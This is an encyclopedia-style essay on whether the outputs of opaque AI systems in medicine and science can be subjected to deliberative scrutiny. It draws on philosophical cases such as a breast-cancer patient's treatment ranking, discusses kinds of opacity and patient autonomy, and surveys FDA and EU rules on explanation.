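# Deliberative scrutiny and the assessment of opaque AI in medicine and science

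## What is deliberative scrutiny, and why are some AI systems said to escape it?

Deliberative scrutiny is the examination of a claim by people who ask for the reasons behind it, weigh them, raise objections and can change the verdict. Doctors practise it when they discuss a diagnosis with a colleague or a treatment with a patient, and scientists practise it when they referee a paper or argue over a result. Both professions now also use artificial intelligence systems, especially deep neural networks, whose results can be very accurate even though nobody can follow how the systems reached them. Some argue that such results therefore fall outside the methods by which medicine and science decide what to accept. Critics reply that evidence of accuracy is enough, or that the results are more open to questioning than they appear.

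In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, the philosophers Bjerring and Busch describe a hypothetical patient, Mary, who must choose a treatment for an aggressive type of breast cancer. Her doctor consults a deep neural network that has learned from the records of millions of patients and is assumed to predict better than any human expert. The network ranks surgical removal of both breasts first and gives chemotherapy and hormonal treatment a far lower chance of success. The doctor can explain the side effects of each option. But Mary would much prefer the hormonal treatment, and when she asks why it ranks so low, he can only tell her that the network is usually right. Because the network's accuracy is assumed, the example isolates the problem of lacking reasons for its predictions. Bjerring and Busch grant that the case is extreme and that many medical systems will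 be easier to understand.

### Scrutiny and testing

If a surgeon had made the same recommendation, Mary could have asked why. The surgeon might have pointed to the size of the tumour, a colleague might have objected that the scan was three months old, and a new scan might have changed the advice. The surgeon's brain is no easier to inspect than the network, but, as *AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out, one can probe a human's decision through conversation. By definition, deliberative scrutiny must be able to change the verdict. If Mary can ask questions but nothing that she or anyone else raises could alter the advice, she has received an explanation without any scrutiny taking place.

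Testing outputs is different from deliberative scrutiny. An engineer sets aside a thousand past cases, runs the network on them and counts how often its answers match what happened to the patients. This gives an error rate without anyone having to ask why the network gave a particular answer. People can still deliberate about the test itself, for example by asking who chose the cases and whether the women in them resembled Mary.

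The phrase "deliberative scrutiny" has no settled meaning in the literature, but it overlaps with several other ideas. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, contrast the opacity of medical AI with the practice of "giving and asking for reasons", on which people base their judgements of moral responsibility. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, comes closest to the phrase. He argues that a doctor's expertise enables her to give advice, but that the advice is legitimate only if the patient could learn the reasoning behind it through deliberation. The conversation need not take place, since Funer accepts that many patients don't want it. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that practitioners should be able to understand and challenge how medical AI reaches its recommendations, because doing so improves their own practice.

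*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats authority in law and politics as rightful only if it offers reasons that the affected public can understand and evaluate. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the whole worry about opacity to the human habit of explaining and justifying decisions, and adds that people want justification only up to a point, not complete transparency.

Legitimacy concerns who may decide or advise, and a legitimate decision can still be mistaken. Deliberative scrutiny mainly concerns epistemic justification, which is what makes it reasonable to believe a claim, as distinct from what makes it right to act on it. It is also narrower than accepted epistemic practice, the methods a field uses to decide which claims to accept and defend. These include trials, replication, calibrated instruments, peer review and expert testimony. Some, like peer review, consist largely of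 deliberation, but others, like reading a calibrated thermometer, involve almost none.

### Why a network's weights do not read as reasons

A deep neural network does simple arithmetic in many layers. Facts about a patient enter the first layer as numbers. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, puts the sum through a fixed function (often one that turns negative sums into zero) and passes the result on. The last layer might output a probability of success for each treatment. During training, a program compares the network's output for a past patient with the correct answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many patients until the errors are small.

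Nobody chose the resulting weights for a reason that anyone could state. Bjerring and Busch contrast this with an older kind of program, the expert system. To build one, an engineer interviews specialists and writes down their knowledge as rules of the form "if this, then that". When the program gives an odd answer, the engineer can retrace the rules it applied, and the specialists will recognise them as their own. A network has no such rules to retrace. Its units do much the same arithmetic as those in any other network, so only the weights can explain what it does in particular, and there may be millions of them. Grouping the weights may not help either. Bjerring and Busch give the example of a network that might have extracted a feature mixing education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. If a doctor read that list to Mary, neither of them would know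 what to object to.

By contrast, a clinic might use a simple risk score. In this invented example, it gives one point for each decade of age above 40, two for each centimetre of tumour and three for each affected lymph node, and it recommends surgery at 8 points or more. A woman of 60 with a two-centimetre tumour and one affected node scores 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, so the clinic recommends surgery. She can see that tumour size contributed most. A clinician who suspects that infection, not cancer, enlarged the node can subtract its three points, which lowers the total to 6 and changes the recommendation. Someone else may dispute the rule itself and ask which study supports three points for a node.

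If the program were a deep network that took in the same three numbers and several hundred others, the colleague could still enter a different node count and run it again. The new output would show whether the recommendation changes, but not whether it should.

The difference may be that the score is linear, meaning that each input adds its own fixed share to the total whatever the others are. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, tests this idea by taking models that people can follow and adding one property at a time. A small amount of nonlinearity does not make a model hard to follow. For example, suppose a model applies two rules in sequence. If the input is above 30, the first rule triples it and adds 4; if the result is above 15, the second rule multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. Otherwise, each rule leaves the number unchanged. An input of 20 gives 83 and an input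 of 40 gives 499, and anyone can work out why by hand.

A model's size, however, can make it hard to follow. A linear model that sorts film reviews by their words is easy to follow when eight favourable words outweigh four unfavourable ones, but no reader can hold thousands of such words in mind. Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for this kind of opacity, though he has no proof that it is the only source. A linear risk score with ten thousand inputs could therefore leave Mary's doctor without an answer, just as the network does.

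### Kinds of opacity

Durán and Jongsma report that in 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people fail to understand algorithms. A company or state may keep the algorithm secret, the person looking at it may lack the technical training, or its scale and way of learning may prevent even trained people with full access from understanding it. Disclosure would end the secrecy, and a doctor who does not read code can rely on an expert. Neither would help Mary's doctor, since by assumption no expert understands the network. Only opacity that comes from scale and complexity can support the claim that a system's results escape scrutiny altogether.

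In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) had already defined opacity in general terms, with scientific simulations in mind. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that matters for judging its result. It is essentially opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know every such element. Humphreys held that most computational processes in science are essentially opaque to humans, because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

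Both definitions make opacity relative to what a person knows. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) concludes that no system is opaque in itself, and that different people need to know different things about it. For many of them, knowing the learned weights would not help. The definitions are also easy to satisfy, since a process is opaque to anyone who does not know a single one of its relevant elements, however much else they know. A system can therefore be essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense while people still have many reasons for and against accepting its results. To show that the results escape scrutiny, one would have to show that scrutiny requires the missing elements.

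Writers disagree somewhat about how deep the opacity goes. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice, at least in their core workings. Søgaard observes that every calculation a network performs on an input is explicit, and that one could in theory print them all out. The two positions are compatible if "in principle" already allows for the limits of human memory and patience. In *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, Schliesser (2026) defines opacity in practical terms, as the inability to survey the steps in time for the person who has to decide. On that reading, opacity depends partly on how much time is available, so a system that is opaque to a doctor in a busy clinic may not be opaque to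 a research team with a year to study it.

Søgaard also separates two things that experts may be unable to work out by inspecting a network:

- **Inference opacity:** they cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input.
- **Training opacity:** they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from the training data.

The distinction between inference opacity and training opacity matches two answers a doctor might give to a patient who asks about a cancer diagnosis. She might say that a patch on the X-ray looks like a tumour, or that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. Inference opacity comes from the network's size, while training opacity arises because a network learns from small batches of data in random order, and a different order can lead to different weights. Even a network with two weights would therefore have training opacity unless someone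 had kept a full record of its training. In the invented risk score, the colleague who removed the node's three points relied on the score having no inference opacity. The critic who asked for the study behind those points was asking about the data the rule came from.

Language models complicate the question because a user can ask one for its reasons. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) notes that a running copy of Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 has no insight into its own underlying machinery either. The model's answer may well contain good reasons for a recommendation, which a doctor and patient can examine on their merits, but it does not establish how the model reached that recommendation.

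### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the argument that opaque systems fall outside accepted practice runs as follows.

1. Accepted epistemic practice in medicine and science requires that claims be open to deliberative scrutiny.
2. The outputs of opaque AI systems are not open to deliberative scrutiny.
3. So the outputs of opaque AI systems cannot be assessed within accepted epistemic practice.

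In this argument, assessing an output means reaching a verdict for or against it that the field would be prepared to defend. The conclusion follows only if the first premise makes scrutiny strictly necessary for such a verdict. If there were other ways to reach a defensible verdict, an output that cannot be scrutinized might still pass.

Two published arguments resemble this one. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* starts from the American Medical Association's code of ethics, under which doctors owe their patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy. It argues that such care requires doctors to be able to explain their diagnoses and recommendations, which a black box leaves them unable to do, so they should avoid relying on it in any straightforward way. This conclusion concerns conduct, and someone could accept it while still believing the network's output. *The Epistemic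 Cost of Opacity*, which concerns belief, considers an opaque system that predicts whether a patient's breast cancer will return, and argues that doctors who rely on such a system may fail to gain knowledge from it. The argument depends not only on opacity but also on the possibility of malfunction, the doctors' inability to check the output and the high stakes. It would be much weaker if a biopsy could confirm the answer the next day.

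Disagreement shows why someone might accept the second premise. When two doctors disagree about a patient, they can compare their reasons and may find that one of them overlooked a test result. A doctor who disagrees with an opaque system can compare her opinion only with its output. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, list among the ethical problems of black boxes that clinicians cannot rationally resolve disagreements with a system without access to its reasoning. They call this the "reconciliation" problem, a name they take from Maya Krishnan. The doctor can defer to the system or overrule it, and she may be able to judge from its error rate which is the better bet, but neither choice involves exchanging reasons about the patient.

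The first premise is harder to evaluate, because "accepted" can refer to what fields do or to what they ought to do. If the premise is about what fields do, it is open to counterexamples. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that medicine routinely uses treatments whose workings nobody understands. If he is right, doctors do not insist on reasons of the kind Mary wanted. If the premise is about what fields ought to do, such examples do not refute it, since a profession can fall short of its own standards. But its defenders must then argue that the standard is a good one, and they cannot do so by pointing to what doctors usually do. It is also not obvious that the standard should be the same for people and machines. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, discusses the charge of "epistemic double standards", which concerns whether AI should have to be more transparent than ordinary human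 reasoners.

"Open" is ambiguous too, because it can apply to a single output or to the system that produces it. Mary is asking about a single output when she asks why the hormonal treatment ranks so low for her. A hospital committee may get full answers about the system, including where the training records came from and how the network performs on women of Mary's age, even if Mary gets no answer to her question.

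*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) discusses a case that shows how a system can be scrutinised without access to its weights. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, so the original result was not due to the network being able to fit any labels. Durán holds that, whatever the score, nobody is justified in believing a person to be a criminal from facial traits alone. This objection requires no knowledge of the network's internal workings, because it concerns the categories, the photographs and the idea that a face could be evidence of a crime, and it counts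 against every output.

### Internalist and externalist justification

The dispute about outputs and systems stems from a disagreement over what justifies belief in an algorithm's output. Durán distinguishes an internalist position from an externalist one. Internalists hold that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm produced it, and the person has reason to think that this was the path. Externalists hold that a person is justified if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time and whose makers specified, coded and maintained it by methods that count as evidence of reliability.

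His example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. An internalist would point to the system's graph of relations between drugs, genes and diseases, which shows baricitinib acting on a protein that helps the virus enter cells. An externalist would point to how the system's makers built and tested it.

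The internalist position fits the argument against opaque systems well, because if only the path to an output can justify belief in it, and nobody can follow the path, then nobody is justified. But deliberative scrutiny is not the same as internalism, since people can ask for reasons without specifying which reasons count. A doctor who defends a network's output by citing its error rate has given an externalist reason, and colleagues can challenge it by asking how the testers chose their cases. Defenders and critics of the argument disagree about whether the doctor and colleagues have then scrutinised the claim about Mary or only a different claim about the network.

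### Three ways to respond

Some writers reject the first premise. Durán and Jongsma do so on the basis of computational reliabilism, the view that belief in an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone understands how it works. They do not think reliability alone justifies a doctor in acting on that output, so people must still deliberate about what to do with a trustworthy result. On this view, Mary's doctor may reasonably believe that the operation is her best chance even though her question about the hormonal treatment remains unanswered, but the two of them must still decide whether she should have the operation.

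Others argue that opaque outputs can be scrutinised. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) responds to Koskinen's argument that developers cannot answer for the processing of opaque systems and that explanation methods cannot supply the public reasons that justification requires. Peters holds that they can, and adds that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in science done entirely by people. Hatherley and colleagues make a more modest claim in defence of post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has given its output. They allow that such an explanation may be unable to justify the output, but argue that it can still help clinicians justify their own decisions, especially alongside information about the system's design and performance.

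Anyone who accepts both premises has reason to restrict the use of opaque systems. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would keep them out of high-stakes work such as medicine and use models that people can follow instead. Funer thinks accuracy is often sufficient, but that a commitment to transparency is crucial for some medical decisions, perhaps most. On that view, a hospital might let an opaque system decide which scans a radiologist reads first, but not whether a woman should have a mastectomy.

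Restricting opaque systems can leave patients worse off. If the network predicts better than any expert, as Mary's case assumes, a hospital that declines to use it will steer some women towards treatments less likely to work. Bjerring and Busch hold that doctors are obliged, other things being equal, to follow a system that knows more than they do. They set this obligation against the patient's need for reasons she can use, and do not try to resolve the conflict.

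## What does deliberation do in medicine that a correct answer does not?

Suppose the answer from Mary's network is correct, and surgery gives her the best chance. Talking it over with her doctor could still matter, because deliberation serves at least four purposes in medicine. It helps apply evidence about groups to one patient, catches errors, lets the patient decide, and helps the doctor learn. If a system's answers were always correct for the individual patient, deliberation would not be needed for the first two. But Mary could receive a correct answer without having any say in her treatment, and her doctor could pass it on without learning anything.

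### From group statistics to one patient

Much medical knowledge consists of statistics about groups. Funer argues that this leaves an "epistemic gap" between the evidence and the individual patient. Researchers generalise, sort people into categories and set outliers aside, but a patient may fit no category well, or may be an outlier. Funer's example is the COVID-19 vaccination campaign of 2021. A patient who had read about rare, sometimes fatal blood clots could learn from her doctor how often they occurred. She might then want to know what that figure meant for someone with her history, which she could not work out from the figure alone.

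Funer argues that doctors narrow the gap by relating the statistics to everything else they know, including theories of disease and standards for judging evidence. They can also explain how they made the connection, and the patient can correct them about her own life.

A network with hundreds of inputs may narrow the gap too. If a treatment works for 60% of all patients but for 85% of those under 50 with small tumours, a system that uses age and tumour size will give a patient in that group a better estimate than the overall average. Bjerring and Busch cite a 2018 study in which a network that read retinal scans had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The difference shrank considerably when the clinicians could also see the medical history and notes they normally use. This suggests that more information about the patient helps, whether or not anyone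 deliberates about it.

No list of inputs is complete, however, and opacity makes it harder to account for what is missing. Suppose a network gives a patient a 70% chance of success with chemotherapy. Her doctor knows that she lives alone, two hours from the hospital, and often misses appointments. If the network has already learned that patients who live far away complete fewer sessions, lowering the estimate would count the same fact twice. The doctor could check which facts earn points in a simple risk score, but with an opaque network she can see only that the address is an input, not how far it already accounts for her concerns. She could rerun the network with a nearer address, but this would give her only a rough idea of how much the address matters.

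### Catching errors

In an example from *Critical Engagement*, by Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, a doctor plans to give a patient treatment X, then consults an AI model that recommends treatment Y. The model is transparent, so she can see that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation. She investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a certain disease, which she had overlooked, so she switches to Y. If she had found that the model was wrong to link the disease with ethnicity, she could have kept to X with more confidence.

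If the model were opaque, she would have to defer to it or overrule it without knowing how it reached its output. Lim and his co-authors think that deferring could weaken her integrity, since she would set aside her own judgement without learning what was wrong with it. They draw on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that people become alienated from what they do when they have to act against their convictions.

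Funer calls this situation a stalemate, though he grants that the disagreement is useful for prompting the doctor to check her work. If she still disagrees afterwards, he doubts that she should leave the choice to the patient, who is vulnerable and no better able to settle it.

The philosophers Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that when an AI system's second opinion contradicts a doctor, another practitioner should resolve the disagreement. But that practitioner can question only the doctor, not the system. *Critical Engagement* quotes Kempt and Nagel as saying that a disagreement with a system nobody can explain is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side".

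A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are two possible treatments, the doctor picks the better one in 80% of cases and the system in 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 72 and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, where the system is right 18 times and the doctor 8 times. A doctor who always defers to the system would be right in 90 cases. If she could work out who was right in every disagreement, she would be right in 98.

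She could also do worse than if she always deferred to the system. If the system's reasons led her to overrule it correctly in 4 cases but wrongly in 6, she would be right in only 88. Experiments do not always find that explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad. The possible gain also depends on how independent her errors are of the system's. If the system erred only in cases where she did too, she would lose nothing by always deferring to it.

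### Letting the patient decide

Bjerring and Busch identify two ideals in patient-centred medicine. The first is to treat patients as people with their own values and circumstances. They think doctors can use opaque systems and still meet this ideal, since doctor and patient can discuss the patient's values and look for another treatment if the recommendation conflicts with them. The second ideal is that doctor and patient should share information and deliberate as partners. They think opaque systems conflict with this one, because a patient can decide rationally only if she can make sense of the medical information, and Mary's doctor could not explain the ranking to her.

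The conflict can arise over a diagnosis or prognosis as well as a treatment. In another version of the example, the network estimates that Mary has a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. When she asks why, the doctor can say little more than that the network is reliable. Bjerring and Busch doubt that this answer is even minimally informative. They add that patients may not trust such advice enough to follow it. The doctor might then feel pressure to recommend a treatment with weaker evidence because he can explain it.

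Funer begins by asking what entitles a doctor to give advice. He adopts the "deliberative model" that Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described in 1992. In this model the doctor explains the clinical situation, helps the patient see which values each option serves, and may argue that some health-related values deserve more weight than others. Because she does much more than report facts, and is advising on someone else's life, Funer ties the legitimacy of her advice to reasoning that the patient could examine. A patient who never asks for this reasoning can still trust her doctor without trusting blindly, because she could have asked. When Funer writes that an opaque system "evades such deliberative scrutiny", he means a system that hides its moral assumptions.

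It is unclear how much of the reasoning Mary must be able to examine. Durán and Jongsma think she needs to understand her options, and her doctor must be able to explain what each would mean for her. Neither of them needs an explanation of the algorithm. The system should rank the suitable treatments instead of naming one, and either the system or the doctor should supply the risks and side effects. In their view, a lack of choice, rather than opacity, threatens a patient's autonomy. A transparent system that offered Mary only surgery would threaten it as much as an opaque one.

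Yet the reason for a ranking can affect what a patient should choose. Hormonal treatment might rank low for Mary because her tumour lacks the receptors through which hormones act, so she has no grounds to hope to be an exception. Or it might rank low because many patients stop taking the tablets when side effects begin. If Mary is confident that she would persist, her chance may be much better than the network's estimate, and she could sensibly choose the tablets. The screen could show the same options, probabilities and side effects in both cases. Durán and Jongsma could reply that a better system would allow for Mary's persistence. If it did so accurately, she would no longer need the reason to judge her chances.

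Even accurate probabilities would not settle which outcome a patient should prefer. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) assume that a system is reliable about the facts and consider what else a doctor owes the patient. In their main example, Alice has advanced cancer and only months to live, and she wants to be alive for her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy, but his software recommends palliative care and gives no reason. The software is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, which multiply time lived by a quality score, where 1 is full health. Bob recommends palliative care because studies show that the software's recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement.

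Suppose palliative care would give Alice three months at a quality of life of 0.9, or 0.225 quality-adjusted life-years, while chemotherapy would give her seven months at 0.35, or about 0.20. Palliative care is the correct answer by the software's measure, but Alice would miss the birth if she chose it.

Bob cannot fix this by ignoring the software whenever its goal differs from his patient's. The software might have recommended palliative care because chemotherapy would not keep Alice alive for six months either, or because the pain would be so severe that she would no longer want to continue. In both cases palliative care might still suit her. Bob and Alice cannot work out which explanation is true just from knowing what the software maximises.

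Muralidharan and colleagues also give an example that involves no computer. A doctor tells his patient to trust him, because he has known her for thirty years and this option is best for her. He is right, and she has good reason to believe him. Muralidharan and colleagues still object that he has taken over a decision that belongs to her. They think he owes her an explanation, which she can follow and assess for herself, of how the treatment serves her values. If they are right, a patient can have the right answer, and good evidence that it is right, without receiving everything her doctor owes her. A patient who asks a trusted doctor to choose for her, as some do, has made a decision of her own, but the doctor in the example never asked his patient whether she wanted that.

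The account a doctor owes a patient need not describe how an algorithm worked. If software recommended palliative care for a patient called Hal, an accurate explanation might show that it gave great weight to his playing badminton. Hal would then know something about how the software reached its recommendation, but not whether palliative care suits him. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that transparency provides the wrong kind of information.

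They propose a hypothetical "Justifiable AI" instead. A second program, based on a language model, would suggest reasons that could support the first program's recommendation, whether or not the first program used them. For Alice, it might suggest that chemotherapy would add only six months to her life, with a moderate loss of comfort. Bob would check this against the medical evidence. Alice would answer that six months is exactly what she wants, and they would choose chemotherapy.

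*Critical Engagement*, which shares two authors with that proposal, compares such a program to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. A persuasive case for palliative care means little to Alice if the program would have made an equally persuasive case for chemotherapy. Bob's check partly answers this objection, because he can compare a claim about survival with published studies, unless the claim is a prediction that only the opaque system can make.

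### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma use an example to illustrate the gap between believing a reliable result and acting on it. An algorithm detects whether a premature baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups accept the algorithm's result, and both could say that they put safety first.

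Their disagreement can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability of infection, *H* the harm of delaying treatment for a baby who is infected, and *h* the harm of giving antibiotics to a baby who is not. Treating immediately does less expected harm if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*. If the risk is 20%, a doctor who thinks delay is ten times as harmful as unnecessary antibiotics compares 0.2 × 10 = 2 with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and treats. A doctor who thinks delay is three times as harmful compares 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 with 0.8, and waits. They can agree that the risk is 20%, and a more accurate algorithm would not settle how to compare the two harms.

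In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept that believing a diagnosis differs from being justified in treating it, but reply that medicine does not always separate facts from values. An algorithm that appears only to diagnose may contain assumptions about what counts as a healthy or normal body. One that recommends a course of chemotherapy may reflect judgements about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth. If the algorithm is opaque, the doctor and patient have little chance of discovering these assumptions and judgements.

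If the sepsis algorithm displays a risk of 20%, each doctor can decide for herself how to weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. If it only sounds an alarm above a fixed level of risk, whoever chose that level has already weighed them. The level would be about 9% if a missed case is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and 25% if it is three times as harmful. A doctor who hears the alarm may take it for a purely medical finding.

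The makers of an alarm can publish the level at which it sounds, so that doctors and parents can argue about it. A network that learned to recommend treatments from past decisions may have absorbed many similar judgements about how to weigh harms that no one wrote down. Opacity is therefore easier to accept in a system that estimates risks and leaves people to compare the harms.

Funer makes a similar distinction. He would allow opaque systems to support decisions that are "medical in the narrow sense", much as guidelines summarise evidence for a type of patient, and he asks for more insight into a system as the moral stakes of a decision rise. Some systems go beyond narrowly medical support. Muralidharan and colleagues point to IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into recommended, to consider and not recommended. This sorting involves a judgement about what matters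 to patients, because the treatments may trade comfort against length of life in different ways.

### Teaching the doctor

The doctor who switched from X to Y learned something she could use with her next patient. Lim and his co-authors call this "critical engagement", in which practitioners assess a model's reasons and revise their own beliefs in response, much as they would with a colleague. The model doesn't have to argue back. They compare the process to reading a letter of advice from a friend, which can change the reader's mind even if the two never discuss it.

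A model's reasons can also help practitioners who are already right. In another of their examples, a nurse sees a patient struggling to breathe and suspects cardiac arrest, but cannot say why. A transparent model also indicates cardiac arrest and identifies a particular breathing pattern as the evidence. The nurse can now defend the suspicion to others and will know what to look for next time.

Researchers can learn in the same way. *Critical Engagement* describes a model that predicted how patients would fare after a form of resuscitation in which a machine takes over from the heart and lungs. The model linked the outcome to creatinine, a substance in the blood that reflects how well the kidneys work. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should receive the treatment. They still need to find out why creatinine matters, but they would not have known to ask without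 some view of what the model relied on.

Clinicians can also learn a little from an opaque system. If it marks a scan as suspicious, a radiologist may look again and notice a shadow she had missed. But if she still can't see what prompted the warning, she learns nothing from it, even when it is correct.

Doctors who rely on a system without understanding it may also lose skills they already have, and then be less able to judge when to rely on it. Distrust is also a danger. In three studies from 2003, people quickly lost trust in an automated aid when it made mistakes they could not explain. Lim and his co-authors expect that doctors who examine a model's reasons will keep their skills and rely on it more appropriately, though the experiments they cite support this only for some tasks and types of explanation.

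They do not claim that these benefits make transparency necessary. An opaque model may be accurate enough to outweigh them, and a transparent one may offer nothing worth learning, like their imagined model that recommends palliative care because of how much yoghurt the patient eats, how many plants the hospital has and the climate of the patient's first ten years. A doctor also has little time to study a model's reasons in an emergency, although she could go over them afterwards. In one study of children whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, each extra minute before an ambulance arrived cut the odds of surviving to discharge by 12%.

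### Legal rules on review and explanation

In the United States, the regulation of decision-support software depends partly on whether a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, lists four conditions for the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as patients' records or published studies, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also enable the professional to review independently the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

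Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it remains a device, and the FDA may require its makers to show that it is safe and effective. A network that reads mammograms is a device however well doctors understand it, because it analyses images. A system like Mary's that worked only from records could qualify for the exemption only if her doctor could review the basis of its advice. In effect, the exemption lets review by doctors replace review by the regulator.

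The guidance is not legally binding, but it indicates what the FDA accepts as a basis that doctors can review. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Mary's doctor could learn from such a description whether the developers had tested the system on women like Mary, but not why it ranked the hormonal treatment so low. The FDA also considers whether doctors have time for a review. National Law Review reports that the agency will take into account how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it.

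*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer, along with a map of the areas it focused on. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist cannot say. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give clear and meaningful explanations to people affected by a decision, and Ankolekar takes this to cover medical recommendations.

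The right appears to be narrower than that. Article 86 of the Act grants it for systems on a list of stand-alone uses, which includes emergency triage. Most diagnostic software is instead classed as high-risk because it is a medical device or part of one.

The EU has also postponed the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before those obligations were due to begin (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The obligations will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 (Taylor Wessing, *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The delay may not extend to the right to an explanation, which is in a separate chapter of the Act. Even the 2028 obligations may not apply in full to medical devices, because the European Commission will be able to limit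 the Act's application where the law on a type of product already contains similar requirements (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*).

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also gives patients safeguards against decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar takes these safeguards, set out in Article 22, to include a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. But a clinician usually makes the final decision, so most medical AI falls outside the article. Ankolekar finds it paradoxical that human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, may weaken their claim to an explanation. The oversight may also be weak. In a study of mammogram reading, wrong suggestions from an AI system drew radiologists towards the wrong diagnosis, whatever their level of experience.

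Neither European law defines a meaningful explanation. Ankolekar would judge an explanation by whether patients can say, after the appointment, what the system recommended, how confident it was, where it is known to perform poorly and what the alternatives were. A patient could do all of this without knowing why the system made its recommendation.

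## What does deliberation do in science, and does opaque AI get in its way?

Mary's doctor owed her reasons partly because the decision was hers. Nobody has to consent to a finding about how a protein folds, so deliberation in science mainly serves to make findings more likely to be right. Scientists expose errors and hidden assumptions by criticising one another's work, and those who did the work can answer for it to people who can't check it. They can also criticise opaque AI, by testing its outputs and disputing its training data, but it is less clear who can answer for a particular output, and whether anyone has to.

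### Work that no single person can check

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out that any one scientist may have examined little of the evidence for a joint result. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have repeated all of the others' work. He thought that either only the group knows such a result, or each author can know it despite trusting colleagues for much of the evidence. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, quotes his conclusion that the trustworthiness of a community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

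Scientists have to trust each other, even though science is often pictured as organised scepticism, a view that *Openness and trust in data-intensive science* traces to the sociologist Robert Merton. They would not need this trust if rounds of systematic doubt eliminated every false claim. But peer reviewers usually read a report of an experiment without having watched it, so they have to assume that the report is honest. Readers who rely on peer review in turn trust the reviewers.

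Koskinen uses the term "necessary trust view" for the position that joint scientific work requires trust between people who can answer for their work, as well as reliance on results. She accepts this view and says it is widely held among philosophers who study how communities produce knowledge. The trust is not blind, because scientific communities train their members, review their work and argue about it, and trust covers only what these controls cannot.

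Arguing about the work matters because scientists may not notice their own assumptions. In 1990 the philosopher Helen Longino argued that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. Archaeologists who assume that men's hunting drove human evolution may take a chipped stone as evidence of hunting, while others who emphasise women's gathering may take the same stone as a tool for preparing plants. Someone who shares an assumption is unlikely to question it, so criticism has to come from people who think differently. Longino held that a community must give people the chance to object, have shared standards for judging objections, and change its views in response to good ones. A journal that printed criticism nobody ever acted on would fail her test, just as an explanation that could not affect Mary's treatment would not count as scrutiny.

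Documentation makes criticism possible long after the work is finished. Suppose a chemist measures the melting point of a new compound and records the sample's purity, the instrument and the rate of heating. Two years later another laboratory gets a figure three degrees lower. Its staff check the record and find that the first chemist heated the sample faster, which can make the reading too high. Most such records go unread, but colleagues can trust the chemist partly because they could check them. Funer makes a similar point about a patient who could ask for her doctor's reasoning but never does.

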